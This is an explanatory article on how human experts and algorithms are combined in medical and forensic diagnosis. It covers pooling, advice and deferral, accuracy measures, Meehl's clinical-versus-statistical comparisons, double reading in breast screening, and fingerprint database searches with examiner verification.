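# Combining human experts and algorithms in medical and forensic diagnosis

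## How human and machine diagnoses are combined and scored

Doctors and forensic examiners increasingly judge a case alongside a classifier, an algorithm that assigns a case to a category or scores how likely each category is. For example, a radiologist and a classifier may judge the same X-ray, a fingerprint examiner and a search program may judge the same print, or a face examiner and a recognition system may judge the same pair of photographs. The practice is most advanced in radiology, which accounts for roughly three-quarters of the approximately 1,400 medical devices using AI that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early 2026, according to Knowable Magazine. People and machines often make different mistakes, so two judgements of a case should be better than one, but whether they are depends on how the judgements are combined and how "better" is defined.

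### Pooling, advice and deferral

A radiologist working alone might rate a mammogram 20 out of 100 for suspicion of cancer, while a classifier rates it 60. If the clinic recalls women for further tests at 35 or above, only the classifier's score would lead to a recall.

Under pooling, the clinic uses a fixed rule, such as an average or a majority vote, to combine judgements that were made independently. The average here is 40, so the woman comes back for tests.

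When the classifier's output is used as advice, the radiologist sees its score of 60, perhaps with a mark on the image, and then makes the final decision. The same two initial opinions can lead to different decisions, because she may look again and find a lump she had missed, or recognise the marked spot as an old surgical scar and keep her first answer.

Under deferral, a rule decides case by case whether the machine or a person gives the answer. The clinic might let the classifier clear every scan it scores below 5 and send the rest to the radiologist, who reads them without seeing the score. This scan goes to the radiologist, who gives it 20, and the woman goes home. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research have proposed dividing cases in much this way. According to *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, from the Radiological Society of North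 America (RSNA), their reason is that radiologists who receive advice do not know when to trust it over their own judgment.

*Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* compares all three arrangements. Four radiologists read mammograms unaided. The researchers then scored the radiologists again under three conditions: after they had seen the software's interpretation, with the software's opinion replacing theirs wherever they were uncertain, and with a union of the two opinions. Every arrangement beat the unaided radiologists, and the union did best, also beating the software alone. Four readers are too few to settle which arrangement is best in general, but the people and the software were the same throughout, so the differences came from how they were combined.

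A radiologist can rely on the machine too much or too little. If the woman is healthy and the radiologist recalls her only because of the machine's 60, that is automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong output when one would have been right alone. If the lump is real and the radiologist dismisses the 60, that is under-reliance, which means rejecting a machine's correct output in favour of one's own wrong judgement. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, list eight patterns, one for each mix of right and wrong across the person's own judgement, the machine's output and the final decision. They call under-reliance in this sense "detrimental self-reliance". Sorting cases into these patterns requires a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice.

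### A thousand mammograms

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that a reader correctly calls positive. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the reader correctly calls negative. Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee (2023), in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, measured both for US radiologists across 458,175 screening examinations with tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in layers. Scaled down to 1,000 examinations, their counts come out like this:

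| | Cancer | No cancer | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 5.8 (true positives) | 77.6 (false positives) | 83.4 |
| Not recalled | 0.8 (false negatives) | 915.8 (true negatives) | 916.6 |
| All | 6.6 | 993.4 | 1,000 |

The radiologists' sensitivity was 87.4% and their specificity 92.2%, but for every woman they rightly recalled, they recalled about 13 who had no cancer. Because prevalence was low, the 7.8% of 993 healthy women who were wrongly recalled far outnumbered the 87.4% of fewer than seven ill women who were rightly recalled. On a test set of 1,000 scans, half of them showing cancer, readers with the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 437 true positives and 39 false positives.

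Recalling fewer women reduces the number of false alarms per cancer found, but false alarms can still outnumber cancers. In the screening programme described in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, two radiologists read each of 22,673 mammograms, and scans that either of them flagged went to a consensus conference. The programme recalled only 3.1% of the women and found 115 cancers, with about five false alarms for each cancer.

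Low prevalence also makes accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, a poor measure. The radiologists in the table were right in 92.2% of cases, but recalling nobody would be right in 99.3% and miss every cancer.

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold. If the clinic recalled women at a score of 20 instead of 35, it would find more cancers but also recall more healthy women. To compare readers without choosing one threshold, researchers calculate both measures at every possible threshold and plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is called the AUC. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means that positives and negatives are perfectly separated. The AUC also equals the chance that a randomly chosen case with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen case without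 it. For example, if two cancers score 90 and 40, and three healthy scans score 60, 30 and 10, the cancer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUC doesn't depend on prevalence, which makes it convenient for comparing studies but also means that a good AUC doesn't show how many healthy people a clinic will call back.

### Agreement, bias and scatter

Reliability is how consistently different decision-makers, or the same one on different days, reach the same conclusion about the same case. Reliable decisions can still be inaccurate, as when two fingerprint examiners attribute a print to the same wrong person.

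In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, five clinicians read children's hip X-rays for fractures, first unaided and then with a classifier's output. Their agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.61 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement. Kappa does not measure accuracy, and readers who all copied a faulty classifier would also agree. In this case, the three junior readers also became more accurate, with their mean AUC rising from 0.735 to 0.818, so the increased agreement was at least partly on better answers.

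Without help, readers differ a good deal. In the tomosynthesis data of Onega and colleagues, the middle half of radiologists had specificities between 90.5% and 93.9%. For the 1,000 women in the table, a specificity of 90.5% would mean 94 false alarms, and 93.9% would mean 61. In the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Measures*, with figures updated to 2021, 72.1% of radiologists had a specificity within the range experts had set as acceptable.

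Error has a part that judges share, which is bias, and a part that differs between them, which is scatter. Suppose four radiologists measure a tumour at 13, 15, 17 and 19 millimetres, and the pathologist who later examines it finds 20. The four average 16, so their shared bias is 4 millimetres on the small side. Their squared errors are 49, 25, 9 and 1, with a mean of 21, and that figure splits exactly:

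mean squared error (21) = bias squared (16) + scatter (5)

Scatter here is the mean squared distance of the four readings from their own average. Averaging the readings removes the scatter of 5 but leaves the remaining squared error of 16. Adding more radiologists with the same bias would not reduce that remainder, but adding a machine that tends to measure tumours too large might.

The benefit of combining yes-or-no answers depends on error correlation, the tendency of two judges to be wrong on the same cases. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz, speaking to Knowable Magazine, imagined a classifier that detects 95% of the nodules on lung scans while radiologists detect 90%. Out of 1,000 nodules, the classifier misses 50 and a radiologist misses 100. If their misses are unrelated, both miss about 5 of the same nodules. If every nodule the classifier misses is also too faint for the radiologist,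 both miss the same 50, and she finds none that the classifier missed. The detection rates are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them alone whether combining the two is worthwhile. Low overlap isn't enough either, because someone still has to distinguish the radiologist's extra finds from her false alarms.

### Augmentation and complementarity

Augmentation means that the combination is more accurate than the human alone, whether or not it beats the machine alone. Complementarity means that it is more accurate than the human alone and than the machine alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the stricter condition in terms of loss, L, a measure of error over a set of cases:

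L(team) < min{L(human), L(machine)}

For augmentation, L(team) < L(human) is enough.

Doctors can do better with software's help than without it and still do worse than the software alone. In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, 61 readers had an AUC of 0.882 unaided and 0.916 with a classifier's help, while the classifier alone had an AUC of 0.947. This is augmentation, so a headline saying that AI helps doctors find prostate cancer would be correct, but many people would wrongly take it to mean that doctor and software together are the best option available.

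In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) explain why people confuse improving on unaided humans with outperforming both humans and AI. When people talk about the promise of combining the two, they assume that the combination outperforms each alone, because otherwise one would simply use the better of them. The paper compares two tasks from a single experimental design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the classifier 73%, and people with the classifier's advice 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the classifier 73%, and people with the classifier's advice 90%. Advice raised people's accuracy more for the reviews (14 percentage points) than for the birds (9), even though people with advice were still less accurate than the classifier on the reviews.

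Augmentation can still be the right thing to measure. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation, and in those cases it is fair to compare the human assisted by the machine with the unaided human.

Comparing trainees who use software with experts who don't can mislead in a similar way. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, senior residents (doctors still training as specialists) reached an AUC of 0.89 with software, close to the 0.90 of unaided consultants. This is weak evidence that the software raised the residents to the consultants' level, because they had already scored 0.87 without it, and a gain that small could be chance. The software alone had an AUC of 0.93, higher than either group.

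The verdict can also depend on the measure. Intussusception is a condition in which one part of a child's bowel slides into the next. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists looked for it on abdominal X-rays:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 49.7% | 77.1% |
| Software alone | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Radiologists with software | 47.6% | 93.0% |

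The combination had higher specificity than either the software or the unaided radiologists, but its sensitivity was far below the software's and no better than that of the unaided radiologists. The software detected 81.7% of the affected children and the assisted radiologists 47.6%, so the radiologists overruled a correct result from the software for at least 34 in every 100 affected children, averaged over the readers. For a condition that doctors must not miss, the higher specificity does little to make up for these missed cases.

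Complementarity is also a relative standard. As Ferrario and colleagues observe, two poor judges can meet it if their combined judgments are better than either judge's alone, even if those judgments are still poor. Performance can also improve across all cases while getting worse for one group of patients.

### Meehl's question

Psychologists compared human judgment with formulas long before anyone trained a classifier on medical images. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether an experienced clinician who weighs information about a person informally predicts better than a statistical rule given the same information. About 20 studies had compared the two by then, and the rule did at least as well as the clinician in all of them, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic)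 Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). In one of those studies, from 1943, college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades after interviewing each student and with access to a file of test results and personal details. A formula that used only an aptitude score and the student's high school record was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

Meehl allowed for an exception, which Recht (2025) retells in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. An actuarial table gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on any Friday. This Friday he has a broken leg, so anybody who knows about it will rightly ignore the table. Meehl accepted that clinicians may notice such things, but he wanted their exceptions counted like any other prediction, by checking how often clinicians are right over many cases in which they override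 the table. Campagner and colleagues turn the broken leg into a formal assumption that there is some chance of the human being right where the machine is wrong. Almost any pair of judges will satisfy that assumption, but it is much harder to tell whether a clinician has noticed a real exception or is following a hunch.

Later reviews had similar results to Meehl's. Grove and Meehl describe an analysis of 136 studies of health and human behaviour, which counted one method as clearly better if its margin was comparable to 60% correct against 50%. The mechanical method was clearly better in 64 studies, the clinicians were clearly better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. In most of the studies, the clinicians had more information than the formula did. Recht reports that a 2006 review of 48 predictions by Ægisdóttir and colleagues favoured the statistical method in 52% of cases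 and clinical judgement in 10%, and found the two comparable in 38%.

Recht argues that the way the comparison is set up nearly guarantees this result. Meehl considered only questions with a short list of possible answers, information in a form that a machine can read, and scoring by average success. Suppose patients are sorted into groups with identical records, and 30 of the 100 patients in one group have a disease. Answering "no" for all of them is right 70 times. A clinician who sees only the same records and picks ten patients to call "yes" can expect to be right about three of those ten and 63 of the other 90, for a total of 66. No judge limited to the record can expect to do better than the best rule for each group, so a clinician can do better only by knowing something the record leaves out, such as the broken leg.

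Grove and Meehl dismissed colleagues' claims to use both methods, because the two can conflict. If an equation predicts that Jones will do well in dental school and the admissions committee predicts that he will do badly, the school must either admit him or turn him away. But the school need not side with the same method for every applicant, and a deferral rule chooses between them case by case. Grove and Meehl also saw no objection to entering a skilled clinician's rating into the formula as another item, which is close to pooling. The reviews compared clinicians with formulas, so they do not show how well a good combination of the two would have done.

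### Reference standards

Researchers score each of these judgements against a reference standard, which is the answer they treat as correct. It may be a biopsy result, the known source of a fingerprint or the verdict of an expert panel.

For the mammograms in the table, Onega and colleagues counted a woman as having breast cancer if she was diagnosed within 12 months of the scan and before her next one. This was possible because their data came from registries linked to cancer records. The National Mammography Database has no such link and so does not record missed cancers. It can therefore provide recall and detection rates, but not sensitivity or specificity. A weakness of follow-up is that a clear scan still counts as a correct negative if a doctor diagnoses a tumour 14 months later. Biopsy is more conclusive, but doctors perform it only on people already suspected of having the disease.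 A panel of experts can judge every case, but the experts' shared biases affect their judgments, and a classifier that detects something they all missed is marked wrong.

The experts being tested can also influence the outcome ratings used to score them. Grove and Meehl suspect this happened in a 1941 study in which psychiatric staff predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, and a staff meeting later rated how the patients had done. This overlap should have favored the psychiatrists, but they correctly predicted only 52% of the full remissions, while a simple 30-item scale predicted 90%.

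In forensic science, researchers need to know who left the print or whose face is in the photograph. They assemble their own test material from volunteers' prints or photographs of people whose identity is known, so they can tell which pairs match. This material may not be as smudged, partial or badly lit as what examiners see at work.

Casework seldom supplies a reference standard. A woman whose mammogram looks normal does not have a biopsy, and no one sees the burglar leave a fingerprint on the window. A conviction does not independently confirm a fingerprint match, because the match may have persuaded the jury. Even a confession may come from a suspect who has just heard about the match. A false match is discovered when other evidence, such as DNA, happens to contradict it. When an examiner wrongly rules out the true source, the police usually look elsewhere, and the error may never be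 discovered.

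## Pooling doctors' readings of mammograms and skin lesions

Studies of doctors who pool their judgements without a machine show what voting and averaging achieve on their own. In *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments* (2016), Ralf Kurvers and colleagues used more than 20,000 diagnoses by over 140 doctors, based on mammograms or images of skin lesions, to find out when a group's diagnosis is more accurate than that of its best member. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, this happened only when the members were similarly accurate. If their accuracy differed too much, the group did worse than its best doctor alone, regardless of the group's size or how good that doctor was.

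The researchers simulated the groups on a computer. Each doctor had already judged the images working alone, so the researchers could pick a few doctors, apply a rule to their recorded answers and check the result against the patient's known condition. They tried two rules, which gave similar results. The majority rule takes the diagnosis that most of the doctors gave. The most-confident rule takes the most confident doctor's diagnosis, so it also works for pairs, where a split vote has no majority.

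### Why similar accuracy matters

Suppose three doctors are each right on 80% of scans and their mistakes are unrelated. All three are right on 51.2% of scans (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and exactly two are right on another 38.4% (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2), so the majority is right on 89.6%. With five such doctors, the majority would be right on 94.2%. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that a majority of independent judges is right more often than a single judge if each is right more than half the time. Voting lowers accuracy if each is right less than half the time. With three doctors who are each right on 40% of scans, the majority is right on only 35.2%.

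Suppose one doctor is right on 95% of scans and each of her two colleagues is right on 70%. The majority is right on 88.9%, so the best doctor would do better alone. Her colleagues correct her mistakes on 2.5% of all scans but overrule her correct readings on 8.6%.

The same thing happens in pairs that follow the more confident doctor. If two doctors are each right on 90 of 100 scans and their errors are unrelated, they disagree on 18 scans, and each is right on nine of those. The pair beats both doctors if the more confident one is right in just over half of the disagreements. If the second doctor is right on only 60 scans, they disagree on 42, and the better doctor is right on 36 of those, or 86%. To beat her, the pair would need the more confident doctor to be right in more than 86% of the disagreements, which is hard to achieve.

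Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) had analyzed the same mammogram readings in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*. They drew random groups of up to 15 from 101 radiologists and found that the pooled decision outperformed the best radiologist in the group. This seems to contradict the 2016 result, but they averaged over 2,500 random draws for each group size, combining groups whose members were similarly accurate with groups whose members were not. The 2016 study examined how the result depends on that similarity. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, have since named the 2016 finding the "proximal accuracy rule" and tested it on face identification.

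### Where the gain stops

Real doctors' errors are not unrelated, because some tumours are hard for everyone to see. For numerical ratings, such as a suspicion score, we can calculate how much this matters. If n judges have errors with the same variance, and any two judges' errors have correlation r, the variance of their average error is:

variance of the average = single-judge variance × (1/n + (n − 1)r/n)

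The first term is each judge's own scatter, which shrinks as judges are added. The second comes from the errors they share, and it approaches r as the group grows. Taking the single-judge variance as 1:

| Judges | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.505 |

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of judges leaves at least half the error variance of a single judge. The average of a hundred such judges is slightly less accurate than the average of two judges whose errors are uncorrelated.

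Votes on mammograms follow a similar pattern, with gains levelling off at around nine radiologists in a study by Wolf and colleagues. On average, a single radiologist recalled 76.2% of the women with cancer and 33.6% of those without. If the radiologists' errors had been unrelated, a majority vote of five would have recalled 90.9% of the women with cancer and 21.4% of those without. Real groups of five did less well. They could either find 86.1% of cancers with about as many false alarms as a single radiologist, or cut the false-alarm rate to 22.6% while finding about as many cancers as a single radiologist.

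These are still large improvements, but they come from a test set in which the radiologists recalled about a third of the women without cancer. In US practice, radiologists recall only about 10% of all the women they screen (Gommers, 2026, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*). Pooling therefore had many more false alarms to remove than it would in a clinic.

### Less scatter, but the same shared bias

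Pooling reduces variation between decision-makers. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2021), in *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy*, repeatedly drew two groups with no members in common and compared their majority decisions on the same images. On average, sensitivity differed by 13 percentage points between two individual radiologists and by 6 points between two groups of five, a reduction of 52%. For skin cancer, the reduction was 54%. Differences in specificity also shrank, and fingerprint examiners showed the same pattern.

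The groups also agreed with each other about individual patients more often than single doctors did. For 71 of the 155 mammograms, two randomly chosen radiologists had at least a 40% chance of disagreeing, and pooling made such cases rarer. Part of the reason is that more accurate judges disagree less often. Two independent judges who are each right with probability a disagree on a share 2a(1 − a) of yes-or-no cases, which is 32% if each is 80% accurate. If such judges form two separate groups of three that decide by majority vote, each group is right 89.6% of the time, and the two groups disagree on 18.6% of cases.

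But groups of doctors can agree more closely and still share a bias. Kurvers and colleagues also estimated each reader's threshold for calling an image positive. Thresholds varied less between groups than between individuals, but the average threshold stayed the same for mammograms and moved only slightly for skin lesions. Pooling therefore reduced the differences between strict and lenient readers without correcting a bias that most of them shared. In the earlier tumour example, large groups of similar radiologists would agree closely with one another, but their estimates would still be 4 millimetres too small.

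When doctors share a large bias, some variation in their judgments can be useful. If 70% of dermatologists would call a particular harmless mole cancerous, a patient who sees one dermatologist has a 30% chance of a correct answer, while a majority vote of nine independent dermatologists would be right only about 10% of the time.

### Majority, confidence and weighted votes

The majority rule requires no information about the doctors, but it treats a missed cancer and a false alarm alike. Under a quorum rule, a clinic chooses what share of votes is enough to recall a woman. A clinic more worried about missing cancers might recall her on two votes out of five. A weighted quorum also gives better radiologists more weight. Wolf and colleagues gave a radiologist who is right with probability p a weight of log(p/(1 − p)). Using natural logarithms, a reader who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20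 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first can outvote five of the second. This protects a group from its weaker members. In the example of the doctor with 95% accuracy and two colleagues with 70%, her vote would always decide the result, so the group would be as accurate as she is.

On the mammograms, the weighted quorum was slightly more accurate than the plain quorum, which was more accurate than the majority rule. But the researchers set the weights using each radiologist's results on half of the mammograms. A clinic would struggle to collect comparable records, because at the US rate of 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, a radiologist who reads 5,000 scans sees only about 33 cancers. In *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) found that doctors who agree more with their colleagues tend to be more accurate, provided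 average accuracy is above 50%, so a clinic could estimate skill without knowing the right answers. However, this method would underrate a doctor who is right about cases that most of her colleagues get wrong.

Confidence is easier to collect, but it is an unreliable guide to who is right. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) found that following the more confident of two people worked well on a perceptual task, but did worse than the better individual when most participants were wrong. He argues that confidence reflects how widely people share an answer rather than whether it is correct.

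The medical evidence on the most-confident rule is mixed too. Kämmer, Hautz and colleagues (2017), in *The Potential of Collective Intelligence in Emergency Medicine*, pooled medical students' diagnoses of emergency cases. Taking the most confident student's diagnosis worked best in groups of up to four, but the plurality rule, which takes the most common answer, did better in larger groups. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, found that plurality voting clearly beat the average general practitioner, while choosing by confidence helped only marginally. The practitioners' confidence tracked their accuracy when they read written cases but not when they saw actors playing patients. Seeing an actor is closer to ordinary practice, which is a reason to be wary of using the most-confident rule there.

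Averaging readers' confidence ratings is safer than following one reader, and it can catch a finding that a majority vote would miss. Suppose three radiologists rate a mammogram 95, 20 and 25 for suspicion of cancer, because only the first looked at the right spot. If the recall threshold is 35, they vote two to one against recall, but their average rating is 47, so the woman is called back for tests. *The wisdom of crowds for visual search* found that averaging confidence beat majority voting on tasks where people search large images.

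### Less expert doctors and open-ended diagnoses

Pooling can also make up for a lack of expertise. In *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, non-experts were right 58.6% of the time alone, 64.9% in groups of four and 68.5% in groups of eight, about the same as the average expert working alone (68.4%). Collecting eight opinions on one mole takes a lot of work, but specialists are scarce in many places, and doctors could give their opinions remotely.

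Gains can be larger when doctors have to name the disease themselves. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) merged physicians' and trainees' ranked lists of possible diagnoses for written cases. Accuracy was 62.5% for individuals, 75.1% for pairs and 85.6% for groups of nine, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The doctors will see you now*. Groups of non-specialists were also more accurate than individual specialists on cases in the specialist's own field.

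In a later study of 1,333 cases, reported by MEDICA, pooling ten diagnoses raised accuracy from 46% to 76%. Pooling can help even when doctors are right less than half the time, because wrong answers tend to scatter when there are hundreds of possible diagnoses. If four doctors in ten name the right disease and the other six name six different ones, the right disease gets the most votes. Condorcet's theorem, under which voting would make such doctors less accurate, concerns questions with two possible answers. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, again found that physician-only groups became more accurate as they grew, with each added physician contributing less.

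### Second readers in screening programmes

Doctors pool their judgements most routinely in breast screening. Programmes in Europe, Australia and New Zealand have two people read each mammogram, and trials of screening software often use this double reading as the comparison. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

In the Dutch system, which Gommers describes, two radiologists read each scan independently. If they disagree about recalling the woman, one of them looks again and may recall her or ask a third radiologist to decide. In 2024 the programme screened 874,391 women, recalled 2.3% of them and found 6,303 cancers. Doctors diagnose about 2,200 further cancers a year in women who had a clear result within the previous two years, so both readers miss roughly one cancer in four. Some of these cancers were not visible on the mammogram, so a third or fourth reader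 would have missed them too.

Most programmes combine independent readings with discussion. In Sweden, a scan goes to a consensus meeting if either reader flags it. In England, a third reader or a group settles disagreements. At most English centres, the second reader can see the first one's decision, so the two readings are not fully independent.

The discussion matters because a second reader finds extra cancers but also raises many false alarms. Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing the pairs of radiologists that double read screening mammograms*, analysed 3.59 million examinations from Sweden, England and Norway. In Sweden, individual readers flagged 36.3 scans and detected 3.1 cancers per 1,000 scans. Pairs flagged 47.8 and detected 3.4 when a flag from either reader counted. That is nearly 40 extra flags for each extra cancer, but these can be resolved well at the consensus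 meeting. Diagnostic Imaging reports that in an English study of 805,206 women, double reading with arbitration found more cancers than single reading and recalled fewer women.

The 2016 result suggests that programmes should pair radiologists of similar accuracy, and the Max Planck Society drew that conclusion for double reading. Gommers and colleagues compared random pairing with six strategies that matched readers who had similar or opposite detection and flagging rates. None differed significantly from random pairing. The two findings are compatible because a pair can beat its better member without improving the programme as a whole. A programme that pairs its best readers with each other must also pair its weakest readers, and the effects roughly cancel out.

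Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2024) modelled individual readers' decisions in a follow-up, *Modeling Radiologists’ Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading*, and found a modest advantage in pairing readers with similar false-positive rates. This reduced false positives with no significant loss of detected cancers. The other strategies did no better than random pairing, and some did worse.

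The main drawback of pooling is that it takes more of readers' time. Double reading the 2024 Dutch scans took about 1.75 million readings, and five readers per scan would have taken 4.4 million. Radiographers trained to read mammograms can do some of this work. They perform as well as radiologists in key respects, according to Imaging Technology News (2022), and England already uses them as readers.

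Wolf and colleagues suggest having two radiologists read every scan and calling in a larger group only when they disagree. In the Norwegian data, readers disagreed on 5.6% of scans. Adding three readers for those scans would bring the total to 2,168 readings per 1,000 women, compared with 5,000 if five people read every scan. However, the larger group would never see a cancer that both of the first two readers missed.

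## Fingerprint examiners and database searches

Fingerprint laboratories also use second readers, but software first narrows millions of stored prints to a short list. A latent print is a mark that someone left unintentionally, often at a crime scene, and may be small, smudged or overlapped by other prints. An exemplar is a clearer print that police took from a known person with ink or a scanner. An Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS) searches a database of exemplars and lists those most similar to the latent print. An examiner then decides whether any of them came from the same person as the latent print.

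### From search to verification

The examiner can give four answers. "No value" means that the latent is too poor to compare. Otherwise she makes an identification (the prints come from the same finger), makes an exclusion (they come from different fingers) or calls the comparison inconclusive. A second examiner may then verify her answer. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports that professional guidelines required verification of identifications but left it optional for exclusions and inconclusive answers. Few laboratories verified exclusions, and fewer still did so blind, meaning that the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion.

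Neither examiner can identify someone the software leaves off the list. *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing*, from CSAFE, a publicly funded forensic research centre at Iowa State University, describes a test of the whole system. Over two years, quality staff at the Houston Forensic Science Center put 376 prints into 144 test cases disguised as ordinary casework. For the prints that examiners searched, the software listed the true source among its top ten candidates only 41.7% of the time. The examiners made no false identifications, and when the software listed the true source, they wrongly excluded it only twice. But they reported no match for 41% of the test prints even though the source was in the database, so most misses arose in the search. Poor prints were the main problem. Examiners reached the correct conclusion for 67.7% of the good-quality prints and 31.0% of the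 worst.

The choice of database may also matter. CSAFE found that about a fifth of 11,812 searches in one laboratory's casework led to an association with a candidate. Searches of the county and federal systems were nearly five times as likely to lead to an association as searches of the state system, although examiners may have sent different kinds of prints to each.

### Larger databases and closer look-alikes

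A larger database is more likely to contain the true source, but it also contains more strangers whose prints resemble the latent. Suppose that one finger in 100 million is similar enough to a particular latent to mislead an examiner. If p is that probability and N is the number of strangers' fingers in the database, then:

chance of at least one misleading print = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With 10 million fingers the chance is 9.5%. With 580 million, the size of the FBI's database in the 2011 study, it is 99.7%, with about six such prints expected on average. The software ranks by similarity, so it tends to put these prints at the top of the list. Better software can make the examiner's task harder, because it finds the look-alikes more reliably. If the person who left the latent print is not in the database, the top candidate is a stranger with a very similar print.

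This worry prompted the FBI to repeat its 2011 study. The FBI Laboratory and Noblis, a non-profit research organisation, explained in their call for participants, *Latent Print Examiner Black Box Study 2022* (2023), that the database had grown and the algorithms had improved, so examiners might now face harder comparisons.

In the best-known error in the field, the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, an American from Oregon, in 2004 after wrongly matching him to a fingerprint associated with the Madrid train bombings. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, attribute the mistake partly to the remarkable similarity of the two prints. The FBI found Mayfield's print only because its software could search tens of millions of prints.

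Examiners call such a pair a close non-match. *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training* (Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues, 2022) reviews tests that included them. In a mandatory test at 125 Chinese agencies, examiners wrongly declared one such pair a match 15.9% of the time and another 28.1% of the time. In two earlier studies, 11 of 124 examiners and 3 of 29 had made the same error on the first pair.

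Eldridge and colleagues also asked experts which areas of skin were most likely to produce close non-matches. They then gave examiners some comparisons based on the experts' choices and others based on ordinary marks. False identifications were rare, and more occurred with the ordinary marks. The participants knew that the study was about close non-matches and were probably more careful than usual, so the result doesn't show that the experts' criteria are useless. But nobody has yet shown that examiners can predict which searches will produce a non-match close enough to cause a false identification.

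### Errors that a second examiner can catch

The repeat study tested whether the larger database had led to more errors. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, assigned 156 practising examiners 100 pairs each from a pool of 300. Each examiner received 20 mated pairs (from the same finger) and 80 nonmated pairs (from different fingers), without knowing these proportions. The examiners gave 14,224 responses, which To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, break down into 2,830 on mated pairs and 11,394 on nonmated pairs.

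| Response | Mated pairs | Nonmated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% (error) |
| Exclusion | 4.2% (error) | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| No value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

One participant made most of the roughly two dozen false identifications behind the 0.2% rate, so the other 155 examiners had a combined rate of about 0.1% or less. In the 2011 study, 169 examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of nonmated pairs, also about 0.1%. Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that false identifications had become more common, and suggest that the precautions some agencies take with database searches may be working. The low average over 151 nonmated pairs suggests that false identifications are rare in typical searches, but an occasional pair could still mislead many examiners, as two pairs did in the Chinese test.

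No two examiners made the same false identification in either study. In the 2025 study, about 75 examiners saw each nonmated pair, so examiners had many chances to repeat one another's mistakes. In the 2011 study, five of the six false identifications involved pairs that a large majority of examiners correctly excluded. A second examiner who judged those pairs independently would probably have disagreed with the first, which would have exposed the error.

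False exclusions are more common, and examiners are more likely to repeat them. In the 2025 study, different examiners reproduced 15% of the false exclusions, so an independent second opinion would catch most of them but not all. Ulery and colleagues found a similar result in 2011, when examiners wrongly excluded 7.5% of mated pairs. If two examiners' errors were unrelated, both would wrongly exclude the same pair about 0.56% of the time (7.5% × 7.5%). The researchers estimated 0.85%, so a second examiner would repeat about 11% of the first one's false exclusions. The pairs most often wrongly excluded usually included a distorted print, in which the ridges seemed to flow differently.

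Laboratories thus concentrate verification on identifications, where errors are rare, and often leave exclusions unchecked. This makes sense if the priority is to avoid convicting innocent people, and it saves a lot of work. The examiners in the 2025 study made about 8,070 exclusions, of which about 119 were wrong. If a second examiner repeated 15% of those errors, checking every exclusion would catch about 101 of them, or one for every 80 extra comparisons.

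Verification gives less protection against close non-matches. If 28% of examiners would wrongly call a particular pair a match, a second examiner has a 28% chance of repeating the first one's mistake, even without knowing what the first concluded. A second examiner who knows that the first declared a match may be more likely to agree.

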